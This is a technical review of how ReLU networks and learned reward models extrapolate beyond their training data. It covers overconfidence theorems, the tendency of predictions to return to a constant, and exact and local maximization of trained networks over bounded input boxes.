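However, a weak penalty may take too long to shrink unused weights. Xu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.00001. At that setting, plain gradient descent would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.3 per cent over 250 passes through 20,000 examples, with batches of 64 and a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and halves every 50 passes.

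For nonzero c, the result depends on whether the penalty includes the bias b. In the affine example with c = 2, minimizing a penalty on both v and b again gives v = 1.2. Penalizing only v gives v = 0 and b = 3, so u has no effect.

### Networks with the smallest weights

Weight decay also affects the inputs that do vary. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes exactly which functions fit every data point with the smallest weights. The networks have one input, one hidden layer and a separate linear term, ax + b. The penalty is half the sum of the hidden units' squared input and output weights, and it leaves out the biases and the linear term.

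Each hidden unit adds one kink. Doubling a unit's input weight w and its bias while halving its output weight a doesn't change the function, so the two weights can always be rescaled to have equal magnitude. The penalty for the unit is then |aw|, which is also the size of the slope change at its kink. The smallest penalty for a given function is therefore the sum of the absolute changes in its slope, which is zero for a straight line of any steepness.

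Beyond the last data point, a kink would add to the penalty without improving the fit, so the function continues the straight line through the last two points. Before the first data point, it likewise continues the line through the first two. The function therefore has a maximum exactly when the first line doesn't slope down and the last line doesn't slope up.

If the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0), every smallest-weight function through them falls without limit on both sides, so its maximum is inside the range of the data. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the function may stay flat at 1, or it may continue both outer lines until they meet at a peak of 1.5 at x = 1.5, because the slope changes by 2 in total either way. A search could therefore find a score above every training target without leaving the range of the data.

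The data for networks A and B are points from the line y = x between 0 and 2. The only smallest-weight function that fits them is the line itself, which has no kinks and no maximum.

Fitting every point exactly also makes the final slope sensitive to errors. Suppose the true function is flat at 1, but the last two targets, at x = 1.9 and x = 2, are 0.9 and 1.1. The line through them has a slope of 2, so the fitted function predicts 17.1 at x = 10. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) cites later work that found either moderate or catastrophic overfitting in such functions, depending on the measure of error.

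The free linear term matters a great deal here. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) notes that when the penalty leaves such a term out, one can add any affine function at no cost. Most networks don't have one, and their slopes have to come from hidden units. Take the line from 0 to 2 again, and compare

relu(x) and 2 − relu(2 − x)

Both functions equal x on the data and have a penalty of 1, the lowest possible without a linear term. The first rises forever to the right, while the second reaches 2 at x = 2 and stays there. Weight decay doesn't distinguish between them, so it doesn't settle premise 3 in this case. In this example, if the network has a free linear term, weight decay favours the rising continuation over the flat one. A, which turns down after x = 2, has a penalty of 2.5. Weight decay works against a downward turn here with or without the linear term.

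Hanin describes the functions with the smallest weights but leaves open whether gradient descent with vanishing weight decay reaches them. He calls this plausible and points out that earlier work on stochastic gradient descent with noisy labels arrived at the same set of functions.

### Deeper networks and training outside the kernel regime

Theorems 1 and 2 cover only infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Ziomek and colleagues prove a more limited result for infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. They show that for some finite training set, the network's output, averaged over random initializations, is unbounded in absolute value. Negating all the training targets negates this average, so some training set must make it unbounded above. The theorem doesn't establish how common such training sets are. Adding a single layer normalization keeps the average output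 bounded.

The predictions of very deep ReLU networks can also vanish or explode within the training region. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that they do neither if the experimenter matches the depth to the stopping time.

Networks of practical width can move their kinks during training, which the kernel regime rules out. Theory that allows this movement relies on other restrictions. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) follows the training of networks with one hidden layer step by step, but assumes that all training inputs are perpendicular to one another, which the paper calls restrictive. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) examines how much the predictions of deep networks with the smallest weights that fit the data change after one training example is replaced, not how they slope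 outside the data. By contrast, the calculation for the unvarying input is exact at any width, and the bound that Melamed and colleagues prove also applies to finite networks.

For large networks, the main evidence against premise 3 is experimental. *Exactness at Inference* discusses a study by Kang and colleagues, who tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with shifted inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended towards a constant close to the best prediction that ignores the input. *Exactness at Inference* attributes this to normalization layers, softmax outputs and high-dimensional inputs. It limits its own claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization. A reward model built on a transformer usually has an unbounded output but contains normalization layers, so the experiments on small ReLU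 networks can't establish how it will extrapolate.

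## Classifiers far from their training data

Most research on what networks do far from their training data concerns classifiers. Two well-known results seem to conflict, but both can be true because they concern different kinds of input. Hein and colleagues prove that a ReLU classifier assigns one class a probability close to 1 when its input moves far enough in almost any direction. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend towards a constant, usually a cautious one.

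### Why confidence approaches 1

Along a ray from the origin, a ReLU classifier ends in one linear region, where the logit of each class k is a straight line sₖt + cₖ in the distance t. Softmax then gives class k the probability

p(k) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp((sⱼ − sₖ)t + cⱼ − cₖ))

The sum runs over all classes j other than k. If sₖ is larger than every other slope, each exponent goes to minus infinity as t grows. The sum then shrinks to zero and the probability of class k tends to 1.

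This is Theorem 3.1 in the paper by Hein and colleagues. It requires that no two classes have the same weights on the inputs in any linear region. A single class then has the largest slope in almost every direction. Ties can still occur in some directions, such as those parallel to the boundary between two classes. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and argue that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it unless its output were constant.

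Network A shows both outcomes. Suppose A(x) is the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2. As x moves right, this gap falls by 0.5 per unit, so the probability of class 2 tends to 1. As x moves left, the gap is zero, which violates the condition, and both probabilities stay at one half however far x moves.

With two classes, a confidence of 99 per cent needs a gap of log 99, or about 4.6, between the logits. If the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, the classifier reaches 99 per cent after about 23 units. Every further 11.5 units divide the other class's probability by roughly ten.

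Confidence can tend to 1 even when both logits fall. If one falls by 1 per unit and the other by 1.2, the gap between them grows by 0.2 per unit while both go to minus infinity. The theorem therefore doesn't establish premise 2, that a score rises in at least one direction. Confidence and score also differ in a reward model trained on comparisons. If answer b stays fixed and answer a moves along a ray, the predicted probability that people prefer a tends to 1 when the reward's slope is positive and to 0 when it is negative. The prediction approaches certainty in both cases, but a search for high reward would follow the ray only when the slope is positive.

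If a class's logit has the largest slope in some direction, no input maximizes the classifier's probability for that class. The probability approaches 1 as the input moves farther in that direction, but never reaches it. The slopes depend only on the direction of the ray, so the direction alone determines which class has the highest probability far along it.

*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to a case where only some inputs grow. Time increases, but the data from a patient's MRI scan stay the same. The fixed inputs only add constants to the first layer's biases, which leaves an ordinary ReLU network in the remaining inputs. The paper's experiments on synthetic and real data show that predictions can reach their limiting distribution at practical time horizons, such as a few years beyond the time points in the context data.

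### Temperature scaling and radial basis networks

A common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a positive number T. Engineers usually choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. In the example above, T = 5 slows the gap's growth from 0.2 to 0.04 per unit, so the classifier reaches 99 per cent confidence after about 115 units instead of 23. The gap still grows without limit, so the confidence tends to 1. As Hein and colleagues point out, letting the classifier refuse to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because its confidence on these inputs is high.

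Their Theorem 3.2 shows that radial basis networks, whose units fade with distance from the training points, don't have this problem. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. Every unit's output is then at most exp(−γr²). For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their output weights, and let M be the largest such total. No logit gap can exceed M exp(−γr²), so with K classes every class probability lies within ε of 1/K once

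r² ≥ (1/γ) log(M / log(1 + Kε))

For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and M = 100, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 at any point more than about 2.6 units from all the training data. A class probability that exceeds 1/K anywhere therefore reaches its maximum at a finite point. The paper describes proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

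### Noise and unfamiliar images

Because Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply directly to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Hein and colleagues ran experiments inside and outside this range. They trained classifiers on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They multiplied images of uniform random noise by a growing factor until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9 per cent.

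For normally trained networks, the median scaling factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 28.1 on SVHN, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid, but after the researchers clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, at least 98.7 per cent of the images still received a confidence above 95 per cent. Clipping sets every value above 1 to exactly 1. At a factor of 8.1, this affects about 88 per cent of uniform noise values, so the clipped image lies close to a corner of the input set.

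The paper also tests two training methods meant to lower confidence away from the data. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalizes the highest class probability on them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) changes each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3 to find a nearby image with high confidence, then penalizes the confidence there.

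The noise images in these tests were shuffled training images and uniform noise, both blurred and then rescaled to the full range. The researchers also tested adversarial noise, which they made with the same kind of search as in ACET training, but with 200 steps instead of 40. The table gives the average confidence, meaning the average of the highest class probability. With ten classes, it can't fall below 0.1.

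| Trained on | Tested on | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST test images | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| MNIST | noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| MNIST | adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
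| CIFAR-10 | noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

CEDA reduced confidence on noise to its minimum on all four datasets. But a search that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 raised confidence back to 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 0.946 on SVHN. The search failed only on MNIST. Low confidence on typical noise was therefore poor evidence that confidence would stay low on noise selected to raise it.

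ACET kept confidence low on adversarial noise on all four datasets with almost no change in test error. But the test used the same kind of noise and the same limit of 0.3 as the training, so it is weaker evidence about other starting points or wider searches. When the search started from CIFAR-10 test images and could change each pixel by at most 0.1, the ACET network's average confidence was still 0.633. ACET also did not change the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look similar to its training images.

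The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. Multiplying noise images by a large enough factor still produced 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor needed rose to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After clipping, the share of enlarged noise images with confidence above 95 per cent was 50.2 per cent on SVHN, 3.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, and zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Training on a bounded set of inputs can thus remove most false peaks inside that set without removing the slopes outside it.

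### Uncertainty estimates far from the data

Engineers sometimes train an ensemble of several networks on the same task and treat disagreement between them as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove in *Know Your Limits* that four common uncertainty scores converge to fixed values as one feature grows and the others stay fixed. They assume that every logit has a nonzero slope in every feature in each network's final region. The scores are the highest class probability, the variance between the networks' predictions, the entropy of their average prediction, and an estimate of mutual information, which aims to isolate the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right weights.

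For example, suppose that ten two-class networks each become certain far along a ray, six of class 1 and four of class 2. Their average probability of class 1 tends to 0.6, and this fixed limit is still a useful warning. If all ten networks choose class 1, the average tends to 1 and gives no such warning. Networks that continue the same trend at the edge of the data are likely to agree in this way.

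Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this on a small dataset of two interlocking half-moons. Single networks, ordinary ensembles and networks with random units switched off all had large open-ended regions of nearly constant uncertainty. The effect was weaker in an ensemble trained to encourage its members to differ. Uncertainty also kept changing near the boundaries between classes, where the theorem's assumption can fail. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the theorem extends to GELU networks. However, the rise in confidence also occurs in GELU networks, because a GELU network has the same asymptotic slopes as the ReLU network with the same weights.

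*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a later comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in two-class problems, supports the theory. Every fully connected ReLU network tested gave extreme probabilities outside the data, with low or zero uncertainty however many training examples it had. Two Bayesian models that don't use neural networks gave probabilities around 0.5 there. The paper suggests that the linear behaviour of ReLU networks may explain their results, and that they might do better on bounded or discrete data.

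Confidence can stay below 1 if the uncertainty of the logit grows as fast as the logit itself. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, achieve this by replacing the trained weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on them and averaging the predictions over it. In the simplest version, only the last layer's weights are uncertain. Let φ(x) be the list of outputs from the last hidden layer, and let the last layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ. For two classes, the average probability is approximately sigmoid(z), with

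z(x) = μ·φ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x))

The numerator is the average logit, and φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x) is the logit's variance. Far along a ray, φ(x) usually grows in proportion to distance, and the average logit and its standard deviation do too. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant. If the average logit grows by 0.2 per unit of distance and its standard deviation by 0.1, z tends to about 3.2 and the confidence to 96 per cent. If the standard deviation grows by 0.4 instead, the confidence tends to 69 per cent.

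In general, the average logit is at most |μ||φ(x)|, and its variance is at least λ|φ(x)|², where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. This gives the bound in their Theorem 2.4:

limit of the confidence ≤ sigmoid(|μ| / √(πλ/8))

The bound is below 1 whenever λ is positive, though it can be very close to 1 if λ is small. A similar bound applies when the weights of every layer are uncertain.

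Averaging lowers the limit, but it doesn't necessarily bring the maximizer closer to the data. In a network whose hidden layers have no biases, multiplying x by t multiplies φ(x) by t, so the size of z increases with t towards its limit. A search for the highest confidence along that ray would still move outward forever, with diminishing gains.

Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the Gaussian partly by checking that confidence was low on noise images. On two-class problems, with the noise multiplied by 100, average confidence was 98.8 to 100 per cent for ordinary networks, at least 95.9 per cent with temperature scaling, and 50.6 to 67.5 per cent with uncertain last-layer weights. The uncertain weights also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, for instance from 96.3 to 76.4 per cent on two-class CIFAR-10. The method does not move the boundary between the two classes, so accuracy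 stays the same.

The proof covers only two classes, and the results with more classes were less consistent. On noise multiplied by 2,000, treating the last layer's weights as uncertain reduced confidence from 98.7 to 17.4 per cent for CIFAR-10, but only from 100 to 99.9 per cent for MNIST. Treating the weights in every layer as uncertain reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6 per cent. The paper's statement that all the Bayesian methods performed well far from the data is therefore too broad.

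### Predictions that return to a constant

Kang and colleagues compare a network's predictions with what they call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, this is the average target. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get a probability of 0.1.

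They trained convolutional networks on images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on Amazon reviews, using eight datasets and three loss functions. The test data included noisy and blurred photographs, sketches of objects, skin images from patients in a different country and reviews by different users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the best constant.

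In one of their experiments, a network learned to predict the reward for each possible response to a CIFAR-10 photograph: 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to photographs of cars, the predicted rewards for naming a class moved towards −3.5, and the system abstained more often.

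The best predicted reward for naming a class fell as the photographs became stranger, which is evidence against premise 3 for typical unfamiliar inputs. But the system could choose only its response, not the photograph, so the experiment didn't test whether some strange photograph would receive a very high predicted reward.

Kang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the weight matrices of a trained network respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features (the activations inside the network) of familiar inputs lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so they shrink as they pass through the layers. Eventually the biases, which don't depend on the input, determine most of the output and produce something close to the best constant.

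The researchers tested each step on rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. The more they changed the images, the smaller the features became in the later layers, and the smaller the share of them in the main directions of the next weight matrix. When they set the input-dependent part of a late layer to zero and ran the remaining layers on the biases alone, the output was close to the best constant prediction. The same patterns appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and tested on sketches.

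This effect doesn't seem to require softmax outputs or normalization layers, to which *Exactness at Inference* partly attributes it. Kang and colleagues also saw the effect in networks with unbounded outputs trained on squared error, including the network that predicted rewards. They found similar patterns in the features of networks with batch normalization, layer normalization and no normalization. This leaves the large number of inputs, the third factor that *Exactness at Inference* mentions, together with the way the inputs change.

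It is less clear why the biases should encode the best constant. One possible reason is how networks learn early in training. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) finds that bias terms in linear and convolutional networks drive the network towards the best constant before it has learned to use much of the input.

Kang and colleagues give a different argument for deep two-class ReLU networks whose only bias is in the last layer. They prove that this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (1 or −1) of the training points with the smallest margin. The bias therefore reflects the balance of classes in the training data only if those points have a similar balance. For networks without any bias, they prove that training can produce weight matrices that keep the output large only for features near a single direction. They hypothesize, but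 don't prove, that the features of unfamiliar inputs usually aren't near that direction.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. It comes from one dataset, and the researchers made the shift larger by keeping only the reviews from new users that the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident about examples they get wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction closer to the best constant.

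Impulse noise, an ordinary image corruption that changes scattered pixels sharply, was also an exception. Blurring the images moved the predictions of a network that estimated age from photographs of faces towards the constant, but impulse noise made the network's features larger and its age estimates higher. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, it continued a trend from its training data, as small ReLU networks usually do.

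*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies a different architecture, tabular foundation models, which predict the label of a new row in a table after reading labelled rows. It proves that all sufficiently distant new rows receive the same prediction, assuming that the model's attention hardly depends on which labelled row it is comparing with the new one. Under this assumption, the model averages over the labelled rows in the same way for every distant new row. The shared prediction needn't be the best constant prediction, and the proof relies mostly on the assumption about attention.

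### Scaled, unfamiliar and selected inputs

A single network can satisfy both results. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t. If an unfamiliar image of normal size produces features so small that the logit gap is only 0.01, the confidence is barely above 50 per cent. Multiplying every pixel by 460 raises the gap to 4.6 and the confidence to 99 per cent. Kang and colleagues mostly changed what the images contained while keeping the pixel values at roughly their usual size, and their proofs assume inputs of limited length. Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs whose size grows without limit.

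Batch normalization doesn't remove this growth. It uses statistics from the current batch during training, but afterwards it normally rescales activations by fixed numbers, which is an affine operation. A trained ReLU network with batch normalization is therefore still piecewise linear, and the theorem applies. Layer normalization can cancel the growth because it recomputes the scale for each input.

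For images of normal size, Hein and colleagues found the same trend as Kang and colleagues. On all four datasets, plain networks were less confident on noise than on their own test images. But the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise was still 0.825, while the best constant answer would have given 0.1. A network's predictions can therefore remain far from the constant answer even on images that resemble nothing in the training data.

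Both results hold for typical inputs but not for inputs that a search has selected. On MNIST, the plain network's average confidence was 0.463 on noise and 1.000 on noise that the search had altered. Kang and colleagues found a similar exception when they changed MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. The altered digits were less familiar than the originals by the researchers' measure, yet the predictions were further from the best constant. The features were also larger in every layer, the opposite of what happened with rotated digits. The researchers suggest that the search aligns the features with the weights.

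When a score depends on many inputs, changes chosen to raise it can have a much larger effect than random changes of similar size. Suppose the score is a linear function of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size but varying signs. If every value changes by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, most of the effects cancel. If every value instead changes by 0.3 in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up, and the total change is about 96 times the standard deviation of the total random change. A network can therefore give ordinary scores to nearly all noisy versions of an image and a very high score to another version in which no pixel value changes by more than 0.3.

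The input that maximizes a learned reward is selected for its high score, so we can infer little about it from the average reward on unfamiliar inputs. Even without gradients, a search can find inputs that score far above average. If the scores on unfamiliar inputs had a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of a million random draws would score about 4.9. The return to a constant makes a high score less likely on any one strange input, but it doesn't limit the highest score a search can find.

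## Maxima over a bounded set of inputs

A ReLU network always has a maximum when every input has a lower and an upper limit, because a continuous function reaches its highest value on any closed and bounded set. That maximum can lie well inside the limits or exactly at one of them, as it did for A and B between 0 and 10.

### Vertices of the linear regions

When each input is limited to a range, the allowed inputs form a box, and the part of each linear region inside the box is a bounded polytope. The network is affine on each polytope, so by the linear programming theorem mentioned earlier, its maximum on each one occurs at a vertex, or corner. At least one maximizer over the whole box is therefore a vertex of one of these polytopes.

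With n inputs, a vertex is a point where n independent constraints hold with equality. Each of these constraints is either an input at its limit or a hidden unit at its switching point, where the number entering its relu is zero. The maximizer is a corner of the box if all n constraints are inputs at their limits, but every input can lie strictly inside its limits if all n are hidden units at their switching points.

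Two inputs are enough to show the possibilities. The first network in this table is C from earlier, which equals A(u) + A(v).

| Network, with u and v from 0 to 10 | Maximizer | Highest value | Inputs at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(u) + A(v) | (2, 2) | 4 | none |
| A(u) + B(v) | (2, 10) | 5.6 | v |
| B(u) + B(v) | (10, 10) | 7.2 | u and v |

The argument guarantees only that at least one maximizer is a vertex; others may not be. On the same box, D equals A(u + v), so it reaches its maximum of 2 along the whole segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Both ends of the segment have an input at its lower limit, but (1, 1) is also a maximizer and has neither input at a limit. If the lower limits drop to −10, the maximum of D rises to 10, and every maximizer has u or v at its upper limit.

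The width of the first hidden layer limits how many inputs the switching units can keep inside the box. Later layers receive the inputs only through the first layer's weighted sums, so switches can supply at most as many independent constraints as the first layer has units. For example, if a network has 3,072 pixel values as inputs and a fully connected first layer of 500 units, some maximizer has at least 2,572 pixel values exactly at a limit.

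This supports the claim about extremes less than it seems to, because such a network gives the same output along at least 2,572 independent directions. It may therefore have other maximizers with every pixel inside its limits, as D does at (1, 1). Convolutional first layers usually have more units than inputs, in which case the count doesn't guarantee any such directions.

In a network with one hidden layer, if the maximizer is unique and j inputs lie inside their limits there, at least j units with negative output weights must switch at that point. If fewer did, one could move those inputs along a line that keeps all of these units at their switching points. Near the maximizer, the other units make the function linear or convex along that line, so it couldn't fall in both directions. At the peak of C, both units with output weights of −1.5 switch.

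### Convex and concave networks

A ReLU network of any depth is convex if no weight after the first layer is negative. The value of a convex function at a weighted average of several points is at most the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every point in a box is a weighted average of the corners, so no point can score higher than the best corner. A convex network therefore always has a maximum over the box where every input is at one of its limits.

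Reversing the sign of a convex network gives a concave one, whose maximum can lie anywhere in the box. For example, −relu(x − 5) − relu(5 − x), which equals −|x − 5|, peaks in the middle of the interval from 0 to 10. A and B are also concave on this interval, because their slopes only decrease, but B has its maximum at the limit. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global one, so a search that only climbs can't get stuck at a lower peak.

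Engineers usually minimize a predicted cost, which is the same as maximizing its negative. If the cost network is convex, its negative is concave, and linear programming can maximize it quickly. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who train convex cost networks for this reason. Maximizing a convex network is much harder, because a box with n inputs has 2^n corners and the maximum could be at any of them.

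### Exact maximization with binary variables

Most trained networks are neither convex nor concave. To find their exact maximum, researchers write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a hidden unit receives the number z, which always lies between L and U, and outputs y = relu(z). A binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is active. The usual encoding has four constraints:

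y ≥ z

y ≥ 0

y ≤ z − L(1 − a)

y ≤ Ua

If a = 1, the first and third constraints make y equal z, and the second ensures z isn't negative. If a = 0, the second and fourth make y zero, and the first ensures z isn't positive. Adding the affine equations between layers gives an exact description of the whole network.

The third and fourth constraints need finite values of L and U. For a first-layer unit, these come from the limits on the inputs. U is calculated by setting every input with a positive weight to its upper limit and every input with a negative weight to its lower limit. L is calculated the opposite way. The bounds on one layer's outputs then give bounds for the next layer. If x runs from 0 to 10, the second unit of A, which receives x − 2, has L = −2 and U = 8. If x has no limits, neither does x − 2, and the encoding fails. This method can therefore find a maximum inside a box but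 can't rule out one outside it.

A solver begins by relaxing the problem so that a can take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow y to be as high as

U(z − L) / (U − L)

This line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph and lies above the graph between them. The relaxed problem is a linear program whose maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum.

An example is A with the extra unit from earlier, A(x) + 0.7 relu(x − 20), for x between 0 and 50. The extra unit has L = −20 and U = 30, so the relaxation allows its output to reach 0.6x. At x = 2 this is 1.2, while the true output is 0, and the upper bound on the score is 2 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 2.84. The actual score is 2, so the solver can't yet rule out a better point. It then splits the problem by whether the extra unit is active. If the unit is inactive, x is at most 20 and the highest score is 2, at x = 2. If it is active, x is at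 least 20 and the highest score is −1, at x = 50. The maximizer is therefore x = 2.

A network with many units may need an enormous number of such splits. In fact, even one hidden layer is enough to encode a famously hard problem. Let c₁ to cₙ be positive whole numbers, let T be a target, and consider

f(x) = Σ |2xᵢ − 1| − |Σ cᵢxᵢ − T|

with every xᵢ between 0 and 1. Since |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z), this is a ReLU network with 2n + 2 hidden units. The first sum reaches n only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1, and the last term is zero only if the weighted sum equals T. The maximum of f is therefore n exactly when some of the numbers add up to T. Deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

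### Network sizes that solvers can handle

Tsay trained networks with two inputs and used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to minimize their outputs. With ordinary training, Gurobi took an average of 2 to 4 seconds for networks with two hidden layers of 25 units each and 2 to 8 minutes for networks with three. With five such layers (125 hidden units), it regularly failed to finish within the 30-minute limit.

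The same study shows that training can make the problem far easier. Tsay added penalties on the distance between L and U and on the gap between the network's output and its relaxed bound. With five inputs and five hidden layers of 50 units, the solver again ran out of time on ordinarily trained networks, but took about half a second on networks trained with both penalties at their weakest setting. The number of units that needed a binary variable fell from 250 to 88. On the two-input functions, that setting also lowered the average test error, while the strongest setting made it 10 to 43 times as large. The penalties change the function the network learns, so where the optimum lies in these networks is only indirect evidence of where it lies in ordinarily trained ones.

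Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, also conclude that current solvers can handle only fairly small networks with a few hidden layers. One reason is that the bounds L and U can grow exponentially with depth, which loosens the relaxation. They simplify a trained network by removing units that are almost always off, treating units that are almost always on as always on, and merging similar units. This cut the solving time for a fuel-production problem by 40 to 50 per cent, with solutions within 1 per cent of the reference. The method identifies these units from a sample of points in the box, so it could remove a unit that matters only near one corner, where the maximum would be if the claim about extremes is correct.

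The number of inputs also affects how hard it is to prove that a maximum has been found. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, tested networks with random weights and found that Gurobi was very unlikely to prove optimality within an hour, except with ten inputs and one layer of 100 units. For larger networks, they use a local search that solves a linear program to find the best point in the current linear region, takes a small step beyond it into the next region, and repeats until the score stops improving.

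Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks: Going Large with Gradient-Based Algorithms*, search much larger networks, with up to 1,000 inputs and eight hidden layers of 10,000 units each. Their method takes gradient steps, moves the point back into the box whenever a step leaves it, and restarts near the best point found when progress slows. It doesn't prove that its result is the maximum. The networks have random weights, as in the earlier study, so the results don't show how training affects the maximizer. The paper compares the scores each search reaches but doesn't report where in the box the best points lie.

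### Where a local search stops

Projecting a point back into a box sets each out-of-range input to its nearest limit. If the score would keep rising past that limit, the input stays there. A gradient search can therefore end at a limit even when the maximizer is elsewhere.

A search that climbs the slope of A(x) + 0.7 relu(x − 20) can miss the maximum. If x is limited to between 0 and 50, a search that starts at x = 30 climbs a slope of 0.2 and stops at x = 50 with a score of −1, although x = 2 scores 2. If the upper limit is 100, the maximum is 9, at x = 100, but a search that starts at x = 5 moves left and stops at x = 2. The end point depends on the starting point as well as on the function, and a search that begins in the data may never find a higher score at the edge.

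### Boxes that the data cover

If the training data fill the box, the network doesn't have to extrapolate, and its accuracy limits how far its maximum can move from the true one. If the network's error is at most ε everywhere in the box, and the true function's highest value inside exceeds its highest value on the edge by more than 2ε, the network's maximum must also lie inside.

One of Tsay's benchmarks, the Himmelblau function, has this property. It has two inputs, each between −5 and 5, and four minima with a value of 0, all inside the box. Its lowest value on the edge is about 109. A network could therefore be off by as much as 54 at every point and still have its minimum inside the box. Tsay trained on 100,000 points spread over the whole box and held back 30 per cent of them for testing. The other two benchmark functions, Peaks and Ackley, also have their lowest points inside the box,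 so an accurate network should have its minimum inside in all three cases, however it behaves outside the box.

Covering a box this well is practical with two inputs but not with 20. A box with 20 inputs has 2^20 corners, or about a million, so 100,000 examples would include less than a tenth of them. In such a box, a point can lie within the limits on every input and still be far from all the data.

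### Optimization over learned models in engineering

Engineers often train a network, called a surrogate, on a slow simulation or on experimental results, and then search for the inputs with the best predicted outcome. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, studied a surrogate that predicts a car engine's torque and its emissions of nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide from the fuel injection rate, engine speed and compression ratio. The training data came from 64 trips of 25 minutes each, with one observation per second.

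The task was to minimize a weighted sum of the two emissions over a 25-minute drive while producing enough torque every second. The compression ratio stayed fixed during the drive, but fuel and engine speed could change each second, so there were 3,001 inputs to choose. When the researchers limited each input to its range in the training data, the solution moved to an area with no data, where the network predicted negative emissions.

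The limits didn't prevent this because they apply to each input separately. Suppose that two inputs each run from 0 to 1 in the data but never differ by more than 0.1. The data then lie in a diagonal band that covers 19 per cent of the box. With ten such independent pairs, the share falls to about 6 in 100 million. A search can therefore leave the region where the data lie even if every input stays within its observed range and none reaches a limit.

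Emissions can't be negative, so the predicted value was certainly wrong. The location is harder to judge because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the true function may have its minimum far from the training data. An engine setting there could still be good.

Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, give a similar example. They trained a network to predict critics' scores for wines from chemical measurements, and searched for the measurements with the highest predicted score. In the data, wines with higher acidity have a lower pH, as expected from chemistry, but the search returned a wine that violated this relationship. Nobody knows how critics would rate such a wine, or whether it could be made, so this example also doesn't show whether the best real wine has extreme measurements.

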